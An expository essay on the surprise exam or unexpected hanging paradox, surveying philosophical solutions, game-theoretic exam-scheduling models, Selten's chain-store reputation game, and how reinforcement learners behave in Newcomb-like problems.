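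Robert Binkley explained in 1968 why that knowledge would fail, using a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did", even though both halves could be true. By Thursday evening, the judge's announcement means "You will hang on Friday, but you don't believe it." The judge's clerk can believe this, but the prisoner can't reasonably believe it about himself, so he should stop believing the announcement.

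Binkley then argued that the prisoner should not believe the announcement on Sunday either. He imagined the prisoner as a perfect reasoner who never forgets anything and expects to keep all his beliefs. If this prisoner foresees that he will doubt the judge on Thursday, he must already doubt him on Sunday. But the prisoner will face Thursday's problem only if he survives until then, and on Sunday he has no reason to think he will. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a person may have reason to defer to what he will later believe, but not to what he would believe in circumstances that may never arise.

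Roy Sorensen argued in 1988 that the prisoner can learn something from the judge. He calls a statement a *blindspot* for someone if it is consistent but that person can't know it. "The number of stars is even, and I don't believe it" is a blindspot for whoever says it, and so is the same remark with "odd". But anyone can believe that one of the two remarks is true. Similarly, the judge is saying that the prisoner will hang on Monday without knowing it beforehand, or on Tuesday without knowing it beforehand, and so on through Friday. The prisoner can know on Sunday that one of these five statements is true.

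If the prisoner survives until Thursday evening, only the statement about Friday is left, which is a blindspot for him. He then no longer knows that the announcement is true, although he has forgotten nothing and the judge has done nothing to become less trustworthy. A hanging on Friday could therefore still surprise him. The clerk can work out that the hanging will be on Friday, but he can't pass this knowledge on to the prisoner by repeating the judge's words. Crispin Wright and Aidan Sudbury argued similarly in 1977 that the prisoner at first has good reason to believe the judge but would lose it on the last evening.

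On Sorensen's account, the prisoner's argument fails at step 2, because he wrongly assumes that on Thursday he would still know the announcement to be true. The one-day version starts on the last evening, so the prisoner can't know this from the outset. Sorensen's account explains both versions and, unlike Quine's, also explains why the judge's words were informative on Sunday.

Sorensen devised a case without any delay to test whether the problem arises only because people's knowledge can change during a week. Five students, Art, Bob, Carl, Don and Eric, stand in line so that each can see the backs of those whose names come before his in the alphabet. Their teacher has put a gold star on one student's back and silver stars on the others. She announces that the student with the gold star must take an exam and won't know that he is the one until they break formation.

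If Eric had the gold star, he would see four silver ones and know that his was gold, so the students rule him out. They then rule out Don, and so on down to Art. This argument depends only on what each student can see at a single moment, so the paradox doesn't require a poor memory. Eric's place in the line corresponds to Thursday evening. If he sees four silver stars, he can't know that the announcement is true, although Art still can.

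### The knower paradox

David Kaplan and Richard Montague tried in 1960 to restore the contradiction by making the announcement refer to the prisoner's knowledge of it. Their judge announces that either the prisoner will be hanged on one of the days without knowing it beforehand, or the prisoner knows this announcement to be false. They then shortened the week to no days, which leaves only the self-referential part, "Someone knows that this sentence is false."

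The sentence "Someone knows that this sentence is false" leads to a contradiction. If it is true, someone knows that it is false, so it is false. It must therefore be false. But anyone who follows this proof knows that the sentence is false, which makes it true. Philosophers call this the *knower paradox*, and they often discuss a simpler example, "Nobody knows this sentence to be true."

Kaplan and Montague turned the puzzle into a theorem. It shows that in a language with enough arithmetic to form self-referential sentences, no concept of knowledge can satisfy three conditions at once: whatever people know is true, they know this principle, and they know whatever anyone can prove from what they know. As Chow points out, the theorem requires people to know only the conclusion of one particular proof, which they can read for themselves, so it doesn't help to object that nobody knows every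 consequence of what they know.

The theorem matters to the study of knowledge, but it probably isn't needed to explain the hanging. The knower paradox closely resembles the liar paradox, "This sentence is false", and it arises without a judge, a date or a surprise. Chow considered it a different problem and left papers only about it out of his bibliography of the hanging puzzle. The one-day announcement already causes trouble without referring to itself, since it mentions only the hanging and what the prisoner will expect.

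### Dietzfelbinger's analysis

Dietzfelbinger argues that the prisoner confuses what the judge will not do with what he cannot do. If the announcement is true, the judge has not decided to let the prisoner live. The prisoner concludes that the judge couldn't have decided to let him live, which doesn't follow. He makes the same mistake about Friday, Thursday, Wednesday and Tuesday, so his argument contains five unjustified steps. By the time he considers Monday, he already has a contradiction.

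A chess player can truthfully tell her opponent, "I will checkmate you in one move", even though she could make other moves. Her opponent may trust her to choose the winning move, but he can't deduce from the rules that she will. Similarly, the prisoner may trust the judge to pick a day that will surprise him, but his trust doesn't remove the other days from the judge's options.

Dietzfelbinger counts a hanging as a surprise if, on the morning it happens, the prisoner can't prove that the judge had no later option. Letting the prisoner live counts as the latest option of all. Which days can surprise him then depends on what the rules allow the judge to choose:

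| The judge may choose | Days that can surprise the prisoner |
|---|---|
| Any day from Monday to Friday, or no hanging | Monday to Friday |
| Any day from Monday to Friday | Monday to Thursday |
| Monday or no hanging | Monday |
| Only Monday | None |

When the judge must choose one of the five days, a hanging on Friday can't surprise the prisoner. But a hanging on Thursday can, because on Thursday morning the judge can still choose Friday, even though that would break his promise of a surprise. If the announcement names only Monday, it can come true only if the law lets the judge spare the prisoner.

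This supports Quine's diagnosis more than Fitch's. Dietzfelbinger credits Quine as the first to argue that the prisoner can't treat the hanging as certain, though he complains that Quine never defined "know" precisely. He rejects the view that the announcement contradicts itself. He finds a contradiction only if the prisoner assumes that every choice open to the judge would produce a surprise. The prisoner learns from the announcement only that at least one would, and he could have worked that out from the judge's aim alone. This remains true even if the prisoner may use the announcement itself in his proofs. Dietzfelbinger also derives the contradiction from the stronger assumption without any self-reference, which suggests that self-reference doesn't cause the problem.

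His solution depends on the prisoner learning very little from the judge. Someone who prefers Sorensen's account could object that a prisoner who trusts the judge seems to learn on Sunday that he will hang that week, not merely that the judge wants to surprise him. Sorensen can accept this and say that the prisoner would lose that knowledge on Thursday evening. But both accounts allow a surprise on the last day only if the prisoner can't be sure then that he will hang.

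### How the prisoner's certainty helps the judge

The judge can follow the prisoner's reasoning, so if the prisoner finds a reason to expect a particular day, the judge can foresee this and choose another. In 1964, Scriven used a similar idea to argue that some choices are unpredictable in principle. He imagined a Predictor with all the information needed to forecast people's choices, and an Avoider who has the same information and wants above all to do something the Predictor doesn't expect. The Avoider can repeat the Predictor's calculation and then choose something other than the predicted action.

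David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that the Avoider and the Predictor may not both be able to finish their calculations. The more the Avoider calculates, the more the Predictor has to calculate to forecast him, and vice versa. Each could finish against a given opponent, but it doesn't follow that they could both finish against each other. Scriven's argument therefore doesn't prove that the judge can always outthink the prisoner.

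The prisoner's argument leaves him certain that he won't hang, so a hanging on any day will contradict what he expects. This includes Friday, which he ruled out because he thought he would see it coming. If he still believes on Thursday evening that he is safe, a Friday hanging will surprise him. A prisoner who had rejected the argument would probably expect on Thursday night to be hanged the next day.

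## Why a surprise examiner must keep the last day possible

The prisoner was trying to predict what the judge would do, so he was the predictor and the judge was the agent. A teacher who plans a surprise exam is in the judge's position. Suppose she has to hold it on one day from Monday to Friday, and her students know her policy but not the day. Each evening they predict whether the exam will be the next morning, and revise if they think it will. If there has been no exam by Thursday evening, only Friday is left, so a Friday exam cannot surprise anyone, and she seems to have no reason to hold one then.

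The examiner should still keep Friday possible. If she rules it out, Thursday becomes the last day, and a Thursday exam is as easy to foresee as a Friday exam was. If she then moves a little of Thursday's probability back to Friday, she loses no surprise, because the students would have foreseen the Thursday exam anyway. But students who reach Thursday morning without an exam can no longer be sure it will come that day, so a Thursday exam can surprise them a little. Their forecasts for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday stay the same, since the change affects only what happens after Wednesday.

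### Matching pennies every morning

In *To give a surprise exam, use game theory* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober models the exam as a series of rounds of matching pennies. Each morning, the teacher decides whether to hold the exam and the students decide whether to expect it. The students win the round if they are right, and the teacher wins if they are wrong, including when they expect an exam that doesn't come. Sober concludes that she should give the last day a probability above zero. In *The surprise exam paradox, rationality, and pragmatics* (2008), Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla describe the model for a two-day week, in which she must hold the exam on the second day if she did not hold it on the first.

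Suppose the loser of each round pays the winner $1. If the teacher hasn't held the exam by Friday, she is certain to lose $1 that day. Let *e* be the probability that she holds it on Thursday if she hasn't already. If the students expect it on Thursday, she loses $1 with probability *e*, and otherwise wins $1 that day and loses it on Friday, so her average result is −*e*. If they don't expect it, she wins $1 with probability *e* and otherwise loses $1 on both days, which averages 3*e* − 2. These are equal when *e* is ½, so she should toss a fair coin. She then loses 50 cents on average, whatever the students do.

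A fair coin is also best on every earlier day, and each extra day halves the examiner's average loss. Over five days, the exam falls on Monday half the time, on Tuesday a quarter, on Wednesday an eighth, and on Thursday and Friday a sixteenth each. She loses 6.25 cents on average, but would lose 12.5 cents if she ruled out Friday.

On Thursday morning the students should act as if they expect the exam three times in four, even though they know its chance is one half. If they expected it less often, the teacher could do better by always holding it on Thursday and avoiding her certain loss on Friday. Sober calls this the *prudential* version of the problem because the students choose what to expect for the sake of the payoff, as they might choose whether to revise.

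In Sober's *evidential* version, the students try to match the teacher's probabilities. According to Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla, Sober holds that both sides would give every day the same probability. They reply that a teacher who wanted to hide her probabilities would choose those at random too, leaving the students no chance of guessing them exactly. They also think this version misses the point, since someone who knows the teacher's probabilities still doesn't know the day. This seems right, and it is why a fair coin toss protects the hider in ordinary matching pennies. In both of Sober's versions, however, the last day has to stay possible.

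The result depends on the students losing something when they raise a false alarm. DeFigueiredo's *Resolution of the Surprise Examination Paradox* (2007) shows this with a line of students like Sorensen's, in which the teacher puts a stamp on one student's back. He suggests that everyone who can't see the stamp in front of him should raise his hand. The student who has it will then always be right, though everyone ahead of him will be wrong. Similarly, students who lose nothing by revising can do it every evening and never be unprepared. Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla claim that a surprise is possible even in a game with a compulsory exam where false alarms don't affect the payoffs. This seems mistaken, because the students could expect an exam every morning without losing anything.

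### One day to study

In an exercise from Tamuz's *PS/EC 172, Set 3*, a student will fail the exam unless he reviews the material right before it. He has time to review on only one of the five days, so a false alarm uses up his only chance. He gets 1 if he chooses the same day as the teacher and 0 if he doesn't. She gets 1 minus whatever he gets.

If the examiner always chose Wednesday, the student would study for Wednesday, and she would then prefer another day, so neither can settle on one day. If she draws one of the five days with equal probability, he has a 1/5 chance of being prepared, whichever day he picks. With any other probabilities, he could raise his chance above 1/5 by picking the most likely day, so the even draw is her best policy. He will often be unprepared even for a Friday exam, because he may have used up his study time earlier in the week.

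Suppose the teacher accepts the prisoner's reasoning and strikes out Friday because everyone would see an exam coming by then. If she picks one of the remaining four days at random, with equal probability, the student has a 1/4 chance of being ready. By the same reasoning, she then strikes out Thursday, which raises his chance to 1/3, and Wednesday, which raises it to 1/2. Once she strikes out Tuesday, she has to hold the exam on Monday. Her policy is then as predictable as it can be, and the student is certain to be ready.

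She can reduce his chance further with more days, to 1/10 over ten days or 1/100 over a hundred. Tamuz also asks for a proof that the game has no equilibrium if there are infinitely many days. This is because, whatever her policy, she could do better by spreading the exam's probability over more days.

### Measuring how surprising an exam is

These games treat every exam as either foreseen or not. But an exam that the students thought had a 10% chance is more surprising than one they thought had a 90% chance. Chow reports Karl Narveson's unpublished idea for accounting for this. Let *x* be the probability, on the morning of the exam, that it comes that day, given that it has not come yet. The exam's surprise is then −ln *x*, where ln is the natural logarithm. An exam with a 20% chance has a surprise of 1.61, one with an even chance has a surprise of 0.69, and a certain one has a surprise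 of 0. *Maximizing Surprise* (Borwein, 2005) explains that the logarithm makes the surprise of two independent events both happening equal to the sum of their separate surprises.

The teacher wants to choose probabilities that maximise the average surprise. Borwein, Borwein and Maréchal solved this problem in 2000, using advanced methods from optimisation theory. Eshragh found a simpler solution in *Surprise Maximization* (2020) that works back from the last day.

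Let *V*(*n*) be the greatest expected surprise when *n* days are left. An exam on the last day is certain, so *V*(1) = 0. With more days left, she holds the exam today with probability *x*, which produces a surprise of −ln *x*. With probability 1 − *x* she waits, and can then expect *V*(*n* − 1) at best. Her expected surprise is therefore

−*x* ln *x* + (1 − *x*) × *V*(*n* − 1).

The slope of this expression as *x* changes is −ln *x* − 1 − *V*(*n* − 1), which is zero when *x* = exp(−1 − *V*(*n* − 1)). Since −ln *x* is then 1 + *V*(*n* − 1), the expected surprise simplifies to *V*(*n* − 1) + *x*. So

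*V*(*n*) = *V*(*n* − 1) + exp(−1 − *V*(*n* − 1)).

With two days left, the examiner should hold the exam on the first of them with probability exp(−1), or 36.8%. The probability of holding it that day is 25.5% with three days left, 19.7% with four, and 16.2% with five. These probabilities assume the exam has not happened yet. The last column below converts them into each day's probability as of the start of the week, and the results agree with those Chow reports.

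| Day of the exam | Best chance in daily matching pennies | Best chance if the student can study on one day | Best chance for expected surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 50% | 20% | 16.2% |
| Tuesday | 25% | 20% | 16.5% |
| Wednesday | 12.5% | 20% | 17.1% |
| Thursday | 6.25% | 20% | 18.4% |
| Friday | 6.25% | 20% | 31.7% |

On Narveson's measure, the best policy makes Friday the most likely exam day, even though a Friday exam surprises no one. Raising the probability of a Friday exam makes the students expect the exam less on each earlier morning, so it surprises them more if it comes then. But it also makes an unsurprising exam more likely, and the policy balances these two effects.

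Eshragh's method uses backward induction, as the prisoner does. The prisoner rules out Friday because a hanging then would not surprise him. Eshragh's method gives Friday a value of zero but keeps it as an option for the teacher when she chooses the odds of a Thursday exam.

Borwein proves that the best chances rise each day, however many days there are. The ratio of the last day's chance to the first's is 1.96 for five days and approaches about 2.13 as the number of days grows. If the exam could start at any moment in a continuous stretch of time, an even spread would be best.

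The gain from fine-tuning the probabilities is small. With an even draw over five days, the expected surprise is 0.957, compared with 0.982 for the best policy. Ruling out days is much more expensive:

| Last day on which an exam is possible | Average loss in daily matching pennies | Chance that the student studies on the right day | Greatest expected surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 6.25 cents | 1/5 | 0.982 |
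| Thursday | 12.5 cents | 1/4 | 0.820 |
| Wednesday | 25 cents | 1/3 | 0.623 |
| Tuesday | 50 cents | 1/2 | 0.368 |
| Monday | $1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether Friday should be the most likely day depends on how surprise is measured. If the surprise of an exam were 1 − *x*, the best chances would be about 26%, 23%, 19%, 16% and 16%, so Thursday and Friday would be the least likely days. Narveson's measure also leaves out the surprise of a morning without an exam. Including it, with the same logarithm, makes the total equal to Claude Shannon's entropy from information theory, and it is then best to give each day the same chance. A Friday exam would then surprise the students as much as any other, but the largest part of the surprise would come on Thursday, when they learned that they had another day to wait. Under all of these measures, Friday should have a positive chance.

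### Certain and probable surprise

The judge told the prisoner that the hanging would surprise him, but a teacher who draws the exam day at random can say only that the exam will probably surprise the students. Borwein says that he does not discuss the logical paradox and asks only how to cause as much surprise as possible. One could object that this replaces the paradox with an easier problem.

A teacher who must hold an exam can't guarantee that it will be a surprise if the students know it has to take place and realize, on the last evening, that it must be the next day. To be sure of surprising them, she would have to avoid the last possible day, but then the day before it becomes the last. DeFigueiredo suggests that she promise an exam that will be a surprise "*with probability 99/100*". She can keep this promise by giving Friday a 1% chance and dividing the rest evenly among the other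 four days. The students can conclude that a Friday exam is unlikely, but they can't rule it out, so they have no reason to go on to rule out Thursday.

If she dropped that last 1%, Thursday would become the last day and her chance of failure would rise to 25%. A commenter on the LessWrong post *bounded surprise exam paradox* makes the same point about choosing evenly among the five days, where dropping Friday raises the chance of failure from 1/5 to 1/4. The commenter adds that she should give Friday an arbitrarily small but positive chance. Because no positive chance is the smallest, she has no best policy under this strict definition of surprise, though she can get as close to certain success as she likes.

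However, meeting this standard may not help the teacher much. Under DeFigueiredo's policy, students who reach Thursday morning without an exam are 96% sure that it will come that day. A Thursday exam counts as a surprise because they are not completely certain, but nearly all of them will have revised. A teacher who wants to find them unprepared has to give Friday much more than a 1% chance of having the exam.

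If the exam comes on Wednesday and surprises the students, the teacher's original, unqualified announcement was true of that week. Likewise, someone who says that it will rain tomorrow has spoken truly if it rains, even if she could not have been sure. DeFigueiredo's further conclusion, that the announcement is false because a true statement must always be true, therefore goes too far. Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla observe that the usual story describes only one way the week could have gone. In another, which storytellers leave out, the teacher waits until the last day and surprises nobody.

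The students can also believe an announcement without being certain of it. In *How to expect a surprising exam*, Kim and Vasudevan (2017) say that a student accepts the announcement if he expects to get the exam on a day on which he expects not to get it. This is possible if expecting something only means thinking it more likely than not. If the exam is equally likely to fall on each of five days, a student who has not yet had it puts the chance of an exam that day at 20% on Monday morning, 25% on Tuesday and 33% on Wednesday. So on each of those mornings he expects no exam that day, but on Sunday he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will come on one of those three days.

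Kim and Vasudevan quote a 1999 argument by Hall that students should think a Friday exam very unlikely. A teacher who waited until Friday could surprise them only because they no longer trusted her to hold an exam, and Hall thinks an honest teacher would not want to trick them that way. In his example, the chances are 31% for each of the first three days, 6.2% for Thursday, 0.7% for Friday and 0.1% for no exam.

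If a teacher followed these probabilities and the students knew it, the expected surprise on Narveson's measure would be only 0.68, because by Wednesday morning the students would be 82% sure of an exam that day. Hall is describing what students should believe about a teacher who has given them no reason to think her devious, so this doesn't refute Hall. Sober's teacher is playing against her students, and they know it, but an exam on Friday remains possible even in Hall's example.

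### Friday morning

Suppose the teacher draws the exam day using the probabilities that maximise expected surprise. The draw picks Friday in almost one week in three. When it does, every student has revised by Friday morning, so an exam would surprise no one and she would still have to spend an afternoon marking it. If she only wanted a surprise, cancelling looks better. CDT recommends cancelling, since that can't change what the students expected earlier in the week. It likewise recommends that an inspector skip a visit when she knows the factory is complying.

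But if the students foresee that she would cancel a Friday exam, and still trust her to hold one that week, then when Wednesday ends without an exam they will know it must come on Thursday. Her greatest expected surprise falls from 0.982 with five possible days to 0.820 with four, however she sets the odds. A Thursday exam would then bring only marking, so the argument for cancelling applies to Thursday too. If the students know she will accept this argument each time, only Monday is left, and they all expect the exam then.

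The students may instead decide that a teacher who cancels exams might not hold one at all. Then an exam on Thursday can still surprise them, because they don't know whether it will come that day or never. An exercise in Feige's *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2013) illustrates this. Each day for up to four days, a teacher may hold an exam and a student may study, and the game ends the first time either of them acts. The student wins if they both act on the same day, or if neither has acted by the end of the fourth day. Otherwise, the teacher wins.

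The teacher's best policy is to give each of the four days a 1/5 chance of an exam and to hold no exam with the remaining 1/5. The student then wins one time in five, whether he studies on one of the four days or never studies. This is the same as his chance in the five-day game, because the possibility of no exam takes the place of Friday. Keeping that last option open still has a drawback for the teacher, because one week in five passes without an exam. If she promised to hold one, she breaks her promise in those weeks.

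A teacher who wants to keep her promise of an exam must therefore be someone who would hold it on Friday. Under policy selection, she should hold the exam if none has happened by Friday, because the best policy includes Friday as a possible exam day. Parfit and Schwarz could accept that this policy is best and still say that she should cancel the exam once Friday comes.

By Gauthier's revised test, whether the teacher should hold an exam on Friday depends on how many exams she sets. If this is the only one, a Friday exam produces no surprise, while a teacher known to avoid Fridays could have expected a surprise of 0.820, so she should cancel. Over a year with 30 weekly exams, she can expect a total surprise of about 29.5 if she keeps Fridays possible and 24.6 if she doesn't, so a Friday exam passes the test as part of that policy. A teacher who sets only one exam and doubts that she would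 hold it on a Friday can ask a colleague to draw the day and hand out the papers, so she has nothing to decide that morning.

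## Repeated encounters: reputation, learning and evolution

A teacher who sets an exam every week can't hide her policy for long, because her students can keep a record. If she uses the odds that maximise expected surprise, the exam falls on a Friday almost one week in three, and ten weeks pass without a Friday exam only about 2% of the time. Students who see no Friday exam in ten weeks can be fairly sure that she avoids Fridays, even if they know nothing else about how she decides. Real predictors often rely on past behaviour in the same way. A blackmailer is more likely to find out whether a target has paid before than to read the target's source code.

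When observers predict an agent's behavior from its past conduct, an act that leaves the agent worse off now can change what they expect of it later. Through ordinary causation, the act may then lead them to treat the agent better, by enough to make up for the initial loss.

### The chain-store game

The economist Reinhard Selten examined this kind of repayment in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and in each town one local firm could open a rival shop. The firms decide one after another, each knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If a firm enters, the store can share the market with it or start a price war.

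| | Firm gets | Store gets |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Firm enters and the store shares | 2 | 2 |
| Firm enters and the store fights | 0 | 0 |

If a firm thinks the store will fight with probability *x*, it expects 2 × (1 − *x*) from entering, which is more than 1 only when *x* is below one half.

Fighting an entrant has a local cost, since the store earns 0 instead of the 2 it would get by sharing the market. But each later firm that stays out raises the store's earnings in that town from 2 to 5. Over 20 towns, the store earns 40 if it always shares and 100 if no firm ever enters. In *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, Trockel (1986) imagines a store that fights the first seven entrants and thereby deters the next nine. It earns nothing in the first seven towns and 45 in the next nine, which is already more than the 40 it would earn by sharing in all 20, and four towns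 remain.

Backward induction leads to the opposite strategy. In the last town, the store has no later firms to deter, so it will share, and the firm therefore enters. In the nineteenth town, the store knows that the last firm will enter whatever happens now, so fighting would gain it nothing and it shares again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 firms enter and the store never fights. This argument is consistent, unlike the prisoner's backward reasoning in the unexpected hanging, which ended up contradicting his own assumptions.

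Selten accepted the argument as game theory but did not expect well-informed players to act on it. Trockel's example shows why. By the induction, the eighth firm should expect the store to share with it, even though the store has just fought seven price wars in a row. Selten concluded that a theory of how people behave has to allow for limited rationality. He proposed that people make decisions on three levels, so that someone can understand the rational solution and still not follow it. He thought one could explain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by supposing that the players come to care about something besides the stated payoffs as they play. He found that explanation less satisfactory for the chain store.

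Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, objects to the certainty in each step of the induction. He asked people to imagine that they could either take a fixed sum or leave the outcome to a stranger, whom he described as very sensible. The stranger would then choose between nothing for both of them and $1 million for the person asked, with $1 for herself. Although taking the dollar was clearly in her interest, the people he asked would always settle for some fixed sum below $1 million.

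Rosenthal therefore wants players to assign probabilities to one another's later moves, as they would to chance events. If the last firm isn't certain that the store will share, it expects to gain less from entering. He argues that such doubts can grow as one works back through the towns, until most firms stay out. This requires the firms to take a fight as evidence that the store is likely to fight again, an assumption he doesn't spell out. If a fight in the nineteenth town left the last firm's estimate unchanged, the fight would gain the store nothing, and the same would be true in every earlier town.

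### How a small doubt deters entry

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, give the firms a reason to treat fights as evidence. They add a small doubt about the players' payoffs to Selten's game, so the firms can't rule out that the store does better by fighting. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published a similar model in the same year. According to Trockel, the unusual store in Kreps and Wilson's model profits from a price war even in the short run, while the one in Milgrom and Roberts's model can respond to entry only with a price war.

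A simplified version shows how little doubt is needed. Suppose the firms think there is a chance *p* that the store's owner enjoys price wars and will fight every entrant. Otherwise the store is ordinary and has Selten's payoffs. In the last town an ordinary store shares the market, so the chance of a fight is *p*, and the firm stays out only if *p* is above ½.

With two towns left, an ordinary store can gain by pretending to be the unusual one. It can't do this every time, because the last firm would then learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway. In equilibrium, the ordinary store fights just often enough that a fight raises the last firm's estimate that the store is unusual from *p* to ½. By Bayes' rule, the total chance of a fight must be 2*p*. After a fight, the last firm is indifferent between entering and staying out, and it stays out two thirds of the time. An ordinary store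 that fights therefore gives up 2 now and gains 3 two thirds of the time, so it is indifferent between fighting and not fighting.

The firm in the second-to-last town stays out if 2*p* is above ½, that is, if *p* is above ¼. One town earlier, a fight only has to raise the next firm's estimate to ¼, so the chance of a fight is 4*p* and the firm stays out if *p* is above ⅛. Each additional town halves the *p* needed to keep a firm out, so with *n* towns left the threshold is (½)^*n*.

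For ten towns the threshold is 1/1,024, so a doubt of 1 in 1,000 is enough to deter entry while ten or more towns remain. In Selten's game, the first 11 firms stay out. When the twelfth firm decides, the chance of a fight is only 25.6%, so it enters. From then on, an ordinary store does no better on average than it would by sharing in every town, so its expected total is 11 × 5 + 9 × 2 = 73.

| Chance that the owner enjoys price wars | Fewest towns left that deter entry | Firms that stay out for certain | Ordinary store's expected total |
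|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 1 | 43 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 11 | 73 |
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 14 | 82 |
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 17 | 91 |

In the first 11 towns of the 1-in-1,000 case, the store never has to fight, because firms stay out when they expect that it would. If a firm did enter the first town and the store shared with it, the store would reveal that it was ordinary. Every later firm would then enter, and the store's total would fall from 73 to 40. CDT recommends fighting that first entrant because the fight would cause later firms to stay away.

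The result depends on what the firms believe. Trockel points out that in both models the firms all agree about the alternative game, its probability and how to revise that probability after a fight. The models also have other equilibria, which the original papers set aside as resting on implausible beliefs. Trockel thinks the doubt is realistic, and that nobody studying actual markets needs to worry about the paradox. But he isn't satisfied with this solution to Selten's original problem, in which the firms have no such doubt.

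In Trockel's own version, the store chooses its response in each town before it learns whether the firm has entered, so it is in effect selecting a policy. He argues that this timing changes nothing important, because the response takes effect only if the firm enters. The single-town game then has an equilibrium in which the firm stays out because it expects a fight. The store loses nothing by planning to fight, since it never has to.

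However, in a single town, planning to fight is never better than planning to share, and it is worse if the firm enters. Trockel agrees that the equilibrium isn't plausible for one isolated town. He thinks it becomes plausible over 20 towns, where a firm that has seen the store fight seven times can expect it to fight again without concluding that the store is irrational.

Selten's claim about how people behave can be tested in a laboratory. *Does Informational Equivalence Preserve Strategic Behavior?* (2020) describes an experiment with Trockel's version of the game, designed to compare a theory of deterrence with a theory of equality as explanations of how people play. If participants in the role of store owner fought, that would confirm what Selten expected of people, but it wouldn't show that the induction contains a mistake, because he never claimed that people follow it.

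### Programs that learn from rewards

Unlike the chain store, which understands its game before play starts, a learning program may discover the consequences of its actions only by trying them. In reinforcement learning, a program chooses actions, receives numerical rewards, and comes to favour the actions that have brought the most reward. *Value-based* learners do this by keeping an estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation.

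Standard theory assumes that the reward depends on the situation and the act. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), study what happens when it also depends directly on the learner's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its acts. In their example, a self-driving car decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers can't tell which it has chosen. The car will have fewer accidents on careful days, and it may learn that careful driving is worth the extra time. But once many such cars are on the road and people know they are timid, drivers may cut them off, so journeys take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears.

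Bell and colleagues give Newcomb's problem the same form. The predictor knows the probability that the learner will take only the opaque box, and it fills that box with the same probability. The opaque box is worth 10 when full, and the other box is worth 5.

| Chance that the learner takes one box | Average reward for taking one | Average reward for taking both | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
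| 99% | 9.9 | 14.9 | 9.95 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.05 |

Always taking one box is the best policy, and it earns 10. But whatever the learner's current policy is, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. A learner that takes one box 99% of the time finds the opaque box nearly always full when it takes both, and concludes that taking both is better. As it takes both more often, the predictor fills the box less often and the learner's average reward falls towards 5, but the learner still estimates that taking both is better.

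The paper proves that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose acts are all best given that the learner follows it. The proof assumes that the learner comes to choose only the acts with the highest estimated values, and that the estimates become accurate for any policy on which it settles. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the learner does what ratificationists recommend without reasoning about causes.

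If the predictor instead forecasts each act separately with a fixed accuracy, the learner faces an ordinary learning problem. It usually finds the opaque box empty when it takes both boxes, so it learns to take only the opaque one. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for computer programs, because anyone with a program's source code may be able to work out its probabilities without knowing which act it will pick. A learner can also settle on one-boxing because it stops trying both boxes early on and never gets accurate information about that option.

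The same theorem has a worrying implication for blackmail. Once a threat has arrived, the stock-trading agent loses less by paying than by refusing, whatever its policy. So if it is a learner of this kind and keeps receiving threats, it can settle only on paying. If the threats stop because blackmailers foresee that it would refuse, the theorem no longer restricts what it would do, because the theorem applies only to situations that the learner keeps meeting. A learner could therefore keep a policy of refusing, but only if it reached that policy before it learned from its losses to pay.

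Ratifiable policies aren't always bad. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy when Death knows the man's probabilities but not his final choice. Bell and colleagues simulated a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, so the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Learners that often tried both options, and only slowly came to prefer the one with the higher estimated value, reliably found this policy. But a learner that always takes the option that currently looks best, apart from rare experiments, can't settle on a mixture like this.

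A problem may also have several ratifiable policies. Suppose the learner plays a game against an opponent with the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing A and always choosing B are both ratifiable, so the learner can settle on B and get half the reward it could have had.

Some learners never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the policy, but they also construct a problem where a broad class of learners almost surely fails to reach one. Another example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with the same probability as the learner, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Simulated learners kept changing their favourite move, in cycles that grew longer over time. Bell and colleagues conjecture that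 this never stops, but they couldn't prove it.

### A learner's design that compares policies

The learner could avoid the second box by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single acts. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) test an agent that compares policies this way. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a decision theory for agents that can't assign meaningful probabilities to every possibility. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a set of hypotheses, works out each policy's worst expected result under any of them, and chooses the policy for which that result is best.

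In their Newcomb experiment, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a probability *p* of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads that policy and predicts one-boxing with probability *p* × (2α − 1) + (1 − α). When α is 1, this equals *p*. When α is 0.5, it is one half for every *p*, so the predictor is only guessing.

The agent's average payoff is $10 times the chance that the predictor expects one-boxing, plus $1 times the chance that the agent takes both boxes. Raising *p*, the chance that the agent takes one box, therefore helps if 10 × (2α − 1) is greater than 1, that is, when the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55. At 90% accuracy, always taking one box earns $9 on average and always taking both earns $2. Aryal and colleagues varied the accuracy from 0.5 to 1 and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The agent made the choice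 with the higher average payoff, taking both boxes when accuracy was below 0.55 and one box when it was above.

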